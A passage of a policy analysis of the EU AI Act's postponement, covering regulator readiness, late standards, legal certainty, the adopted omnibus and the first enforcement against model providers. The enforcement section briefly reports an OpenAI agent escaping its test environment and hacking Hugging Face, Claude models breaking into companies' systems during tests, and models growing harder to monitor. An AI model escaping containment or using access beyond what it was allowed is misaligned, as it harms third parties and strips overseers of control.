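Belda's claim only partly supports the case against delay. It suggests that a government that started early could have a regulator in place on time, but it was a forecast, and because the rules were postponed, nobody will learn whether the agency could have enforced the high-risk rules in August 2026. Even with a regulator ready to inspect them, companies would still rely on the harmonised standards for guidance on how to comply, and Spain could not produce those alone.

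Other countries were slower. In 2025, Toffaletti found only eight member states with clearly named supervisors. A day after enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement still depended on governments naming national authorities and giving them enough resources.

Many of the standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were also still in development in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). In November the Commission was still consulting on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which some organisations must complete before they use a high-risk system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives 15 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Under the original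 timetable, these organisations would have had to complete the assessment from August 2026, at least five months before the template could be finished.

This is good evidence for the advocates of delay, though it is probably weaker than it seems. Once a postponement looked likely, officials and standards bodies had less reason to hurry, so some of what was missing in late 2026 might have been ready if the deadline had not moved.

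In July 2025 a coalition of civil society groups that opposed delay wrote to the Commission that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. The coalition cited a report on industry's influence over the standards by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that had signed the letter, but gave no separate evidence that companies had caused the delay. If the coalition was right, large companies with experts on the standards committees had a weak claim to more time, but small companies with no one on the committees would still have had no standard to follow.

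The rules for general-purpose models show what can happen when a deadline is kept even though the compliance tools are late. The final code of practice came out about three weeks before the duties applied in August 2025. For the next year, the AI Office could engage with providers only informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

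Late guidance therefore did not require delaying the law, which supports the opponents of delay. But that informal year of leniency also supports the companies' argument that they need time to adjust. The same arrangement would be harder to run for high-risk systems, because authorities in 27 countries supervise most of them and would all have to be lenient in the same way.

### Whether postponement creates legal certainty

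Both sides said they wanted legal certainty. By that, companies meant knowing what a rule requires before it binds them, while the civil society groups meant not changing a law soon after the EU adopts it.

The groups set out their view in the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations. The letter was sent on 9 July to Virkkunen and two other commissioners. Its signatories were 43 organisations, including Amnesty International and the European consumer body BEUC, and nine individual experts, most of them academics. They warned that a limited reopening of the Act might not stay limited. In their view, the Commission's first simplification package, on companies' sustainability duties, had gone far beyond its stated aims. They asked for a full impact assessment and a public consultation before any change.

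Much of this warning proved accurate. The November 2025 proposal combined the delay with permanent changes, and the Commission did not do a full impact assessment. For more than eight months, companies had to plan for two possible start dates. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had prepared on time had spent their money early, while competitors that had counted on a delay gained 16 months. Companies may well remember this when they face the next deadline. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) similarly argues that powerful companies can treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

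Advocates of delay can reply that the uncertainty is over because the final law sets fixed dates. The Commission had proposed dates that depended on a later decision. White & Case welcomed the certainty of fixed dates but added that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, responded to Draghi in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act*, writing that pauses "do not solve design flaws, they expose them". The Act began as a law about uses of AI, and legislators had to add a layer based on models' capabilities after ChatGPT appeared. Schrepel expects technology to outpace the law again and considers the Commission's procedures for updating it too slow. He proposes collecting data on the law's effects and setting thresholds that trigger a revision, such as a number of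 reported incidents or a level of compliance costs for small companies.

Schrepel's argument is a problem for both sides, because neither a pause alone nor enforcing the Act as written would fix the flaws he describes. It also weakens Draghi's case for waiting until the drawbacks are understood, since rules that nobody has to follow produce little evidence about their drawbacks. But Schrepel's remedy would make planning harder for companies, which could not know when the next threshold would change their duties. None of the main changes in the AI omnibus works this way.

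A middle position is that a short, fixed delay differs from deregulation. The one-year postponement that France and Germany supported in November 2025 came close to this position. The distinction holds if the new date is final and the same duties apply then. The omnibus sets firm dates, although a second postponement is easier to imagine after the first. It leaves most of the duties intact, but the high-risk rules largely exempt systems already on the market, so each month of delay adds products that may never have to comply.

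### Whether the Act itself was sound

Artigas had defended the Act in 2024 as a source of trust, and in the March 2025 letter she and her co-signatories treated the negotiated text as clear and worth enforcing in full. Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's draft, came to nearly the opposite view, which he explained in an interview with the Swiss newspaper Neue Zürcher Zeitung on 12 September 2025. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a Silicon Continent blog post hostile to the Act, quotes the interview at length.

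Mazzini blamed the timing. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council was a week from finalising its position on a law the Commission had designed before such systems were in wide use. He said the shock created "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", and that everyone was keen to pass something quickly because the Commission's and Parliament's terms were ending in 2024. In Silicon Continent's summary, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished text when they should have started a separate process. Mazzini wanted the EU to stop the law and undo the parts that already applied, or to change it substantially. He had come to doubt "whether AI technology should be regulated at all" and would have preferred to close specific gaps in existing law.

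The timeline supports part of this account, since negotiators provisionally settled the late-added rules for AI models in a single session. Rushed negotiations can produce bad drafting, and the dispute over what "systemic risk" covers suggests they did here.

But haste does not explain the part of the Act that caused the most trouble. Silicon Continent itself points out that the high-risk categories predate the rush over ChatGPT. Mazzini and his colleagues drafted those rules without that pressure, yet the EU had to postpone them, while the hurried chapter on models began to apply on time.

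Silicon Continent's main example of the Act's burden on business is an unnamed American entrepreneur whose tool adapts lessons to each pupil. The entrepreneur would not enter the European market because the product "would soon be illegal". The Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions, except for medical and safety uses. It otherwise permits such a tool but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties may be expensive enough to deter a start-up, but one anecdote cannot show how often that happens.

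Some critics thought the Act was too weak. Anabel Arias, of the Spanish consumer federation CECU, told de la Serna in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (2026) that people should lower their expectations, because the Act regulates a technology and does not protect rights the way EU data protection law does. Her criticism would lead to stronger rights and Mazzini's to repeal or a rewrite, so neither supports delaying the same duties by 16 months.

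### The AI omnibus as adopted

Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). More than a quarter of the members who took part abstained, so support was weaker than it looks from the small number of votes against. The Council adopted the text on 29 June, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

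The co-legislators accepted the longest delay that the Commission had proposed but changed much of the rest.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Six months after a Commission decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Twelve months after the decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
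| Registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | No duty | Duty kept, with less information required |
| Staff understanding of AI | No general duty on companies | Companies must support it but need not ensure it |
| Machine-readable marks on output from generative systems already on the market | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
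| AI in machinery | Act's high-risk rules apply directly | Machinery law applies, with AI requirements to follow |

Without the restored registration duty, outsiders would rarely learn that a provider had judged its own system not to be high-risk. EDRi counted the duty's survival as a success but objected that the public will see less information. The new ban covers systems made to produce the prohibited material and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing it.

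Other changes favoured companies. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's statement on the final vote, the Commission can add AI requirements for health and safety under the machinery law. EDRi answered that machinery law deals with physical safety and may miss systems that monitor workers or set their pace. The co-legislators also narrowed the definition of "safety component", one of the main ways AI in a product becomes high-risk. A function that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically counts as one if its failure would endanger nobody. Governments got another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes.

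Companies therefore won on the high-risk dates and on machinery. They did not get the two-year pause the chief executives had requested, or any delay to the duties on models. Small companies did not get the guarantee Toffaletti wanted, since the rules will now start on the fixed dates even if the standards are unfinished. Opponents of deregulation lost on timing but recovered the registration duty and part of the staff-training duty, and gained a ban the Commission had not proposed. *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), from the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, judged that the law mainly postpones the high-risk rules and provides less other relief than expected.

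### The first enforcement against model providers

The Commission could begin enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It already had a case to examine, because an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Officials told Foo that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission before the incidents became public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

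The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. Developers of some of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use of their models after release. Virkkunen described these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients.

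On 11 September, Commission spokesman Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that such an order usually follows a dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments, and that the Commission can also fine a provider for giving false or incomplete answers to its requests.

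By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026). In November the Commission asked further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, changes to the companies' safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

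These events support the case for keeping the rules for models on schedule. Under the two-year pause that the chief executives and Czechia wanted, the duties would not have applied until August 2027, and the Commission would have had to rely on the companies' goodwill. But they do not show that the rules prevent harm, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks had applied for almost a year when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents.

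They also exposed a possible gap in the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exemption leaves the AI Office without authority over model testing. If they are right, the Commission has little legal power over a model that escapes during tests before its release. This would not support either side of the argument about dates, because the exemption would have been the same under any timetable. It gives some support to Schrepel's view that technology changes faster than the text of the law.

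The AI Office's capacity is also in doubt. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. Virkkunen gave somewhat higher figures in a parliamentary answer: more than 140 people in the whole office, with over 40 in its safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The omnibus requires the Commission to give the office adequate resources, but it also gives the office more AI systems to supervise.

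In November, The Future Society and other groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond requests for information and use the full range of powers, including fines and removal from the market. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on providers' declarations about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check them.
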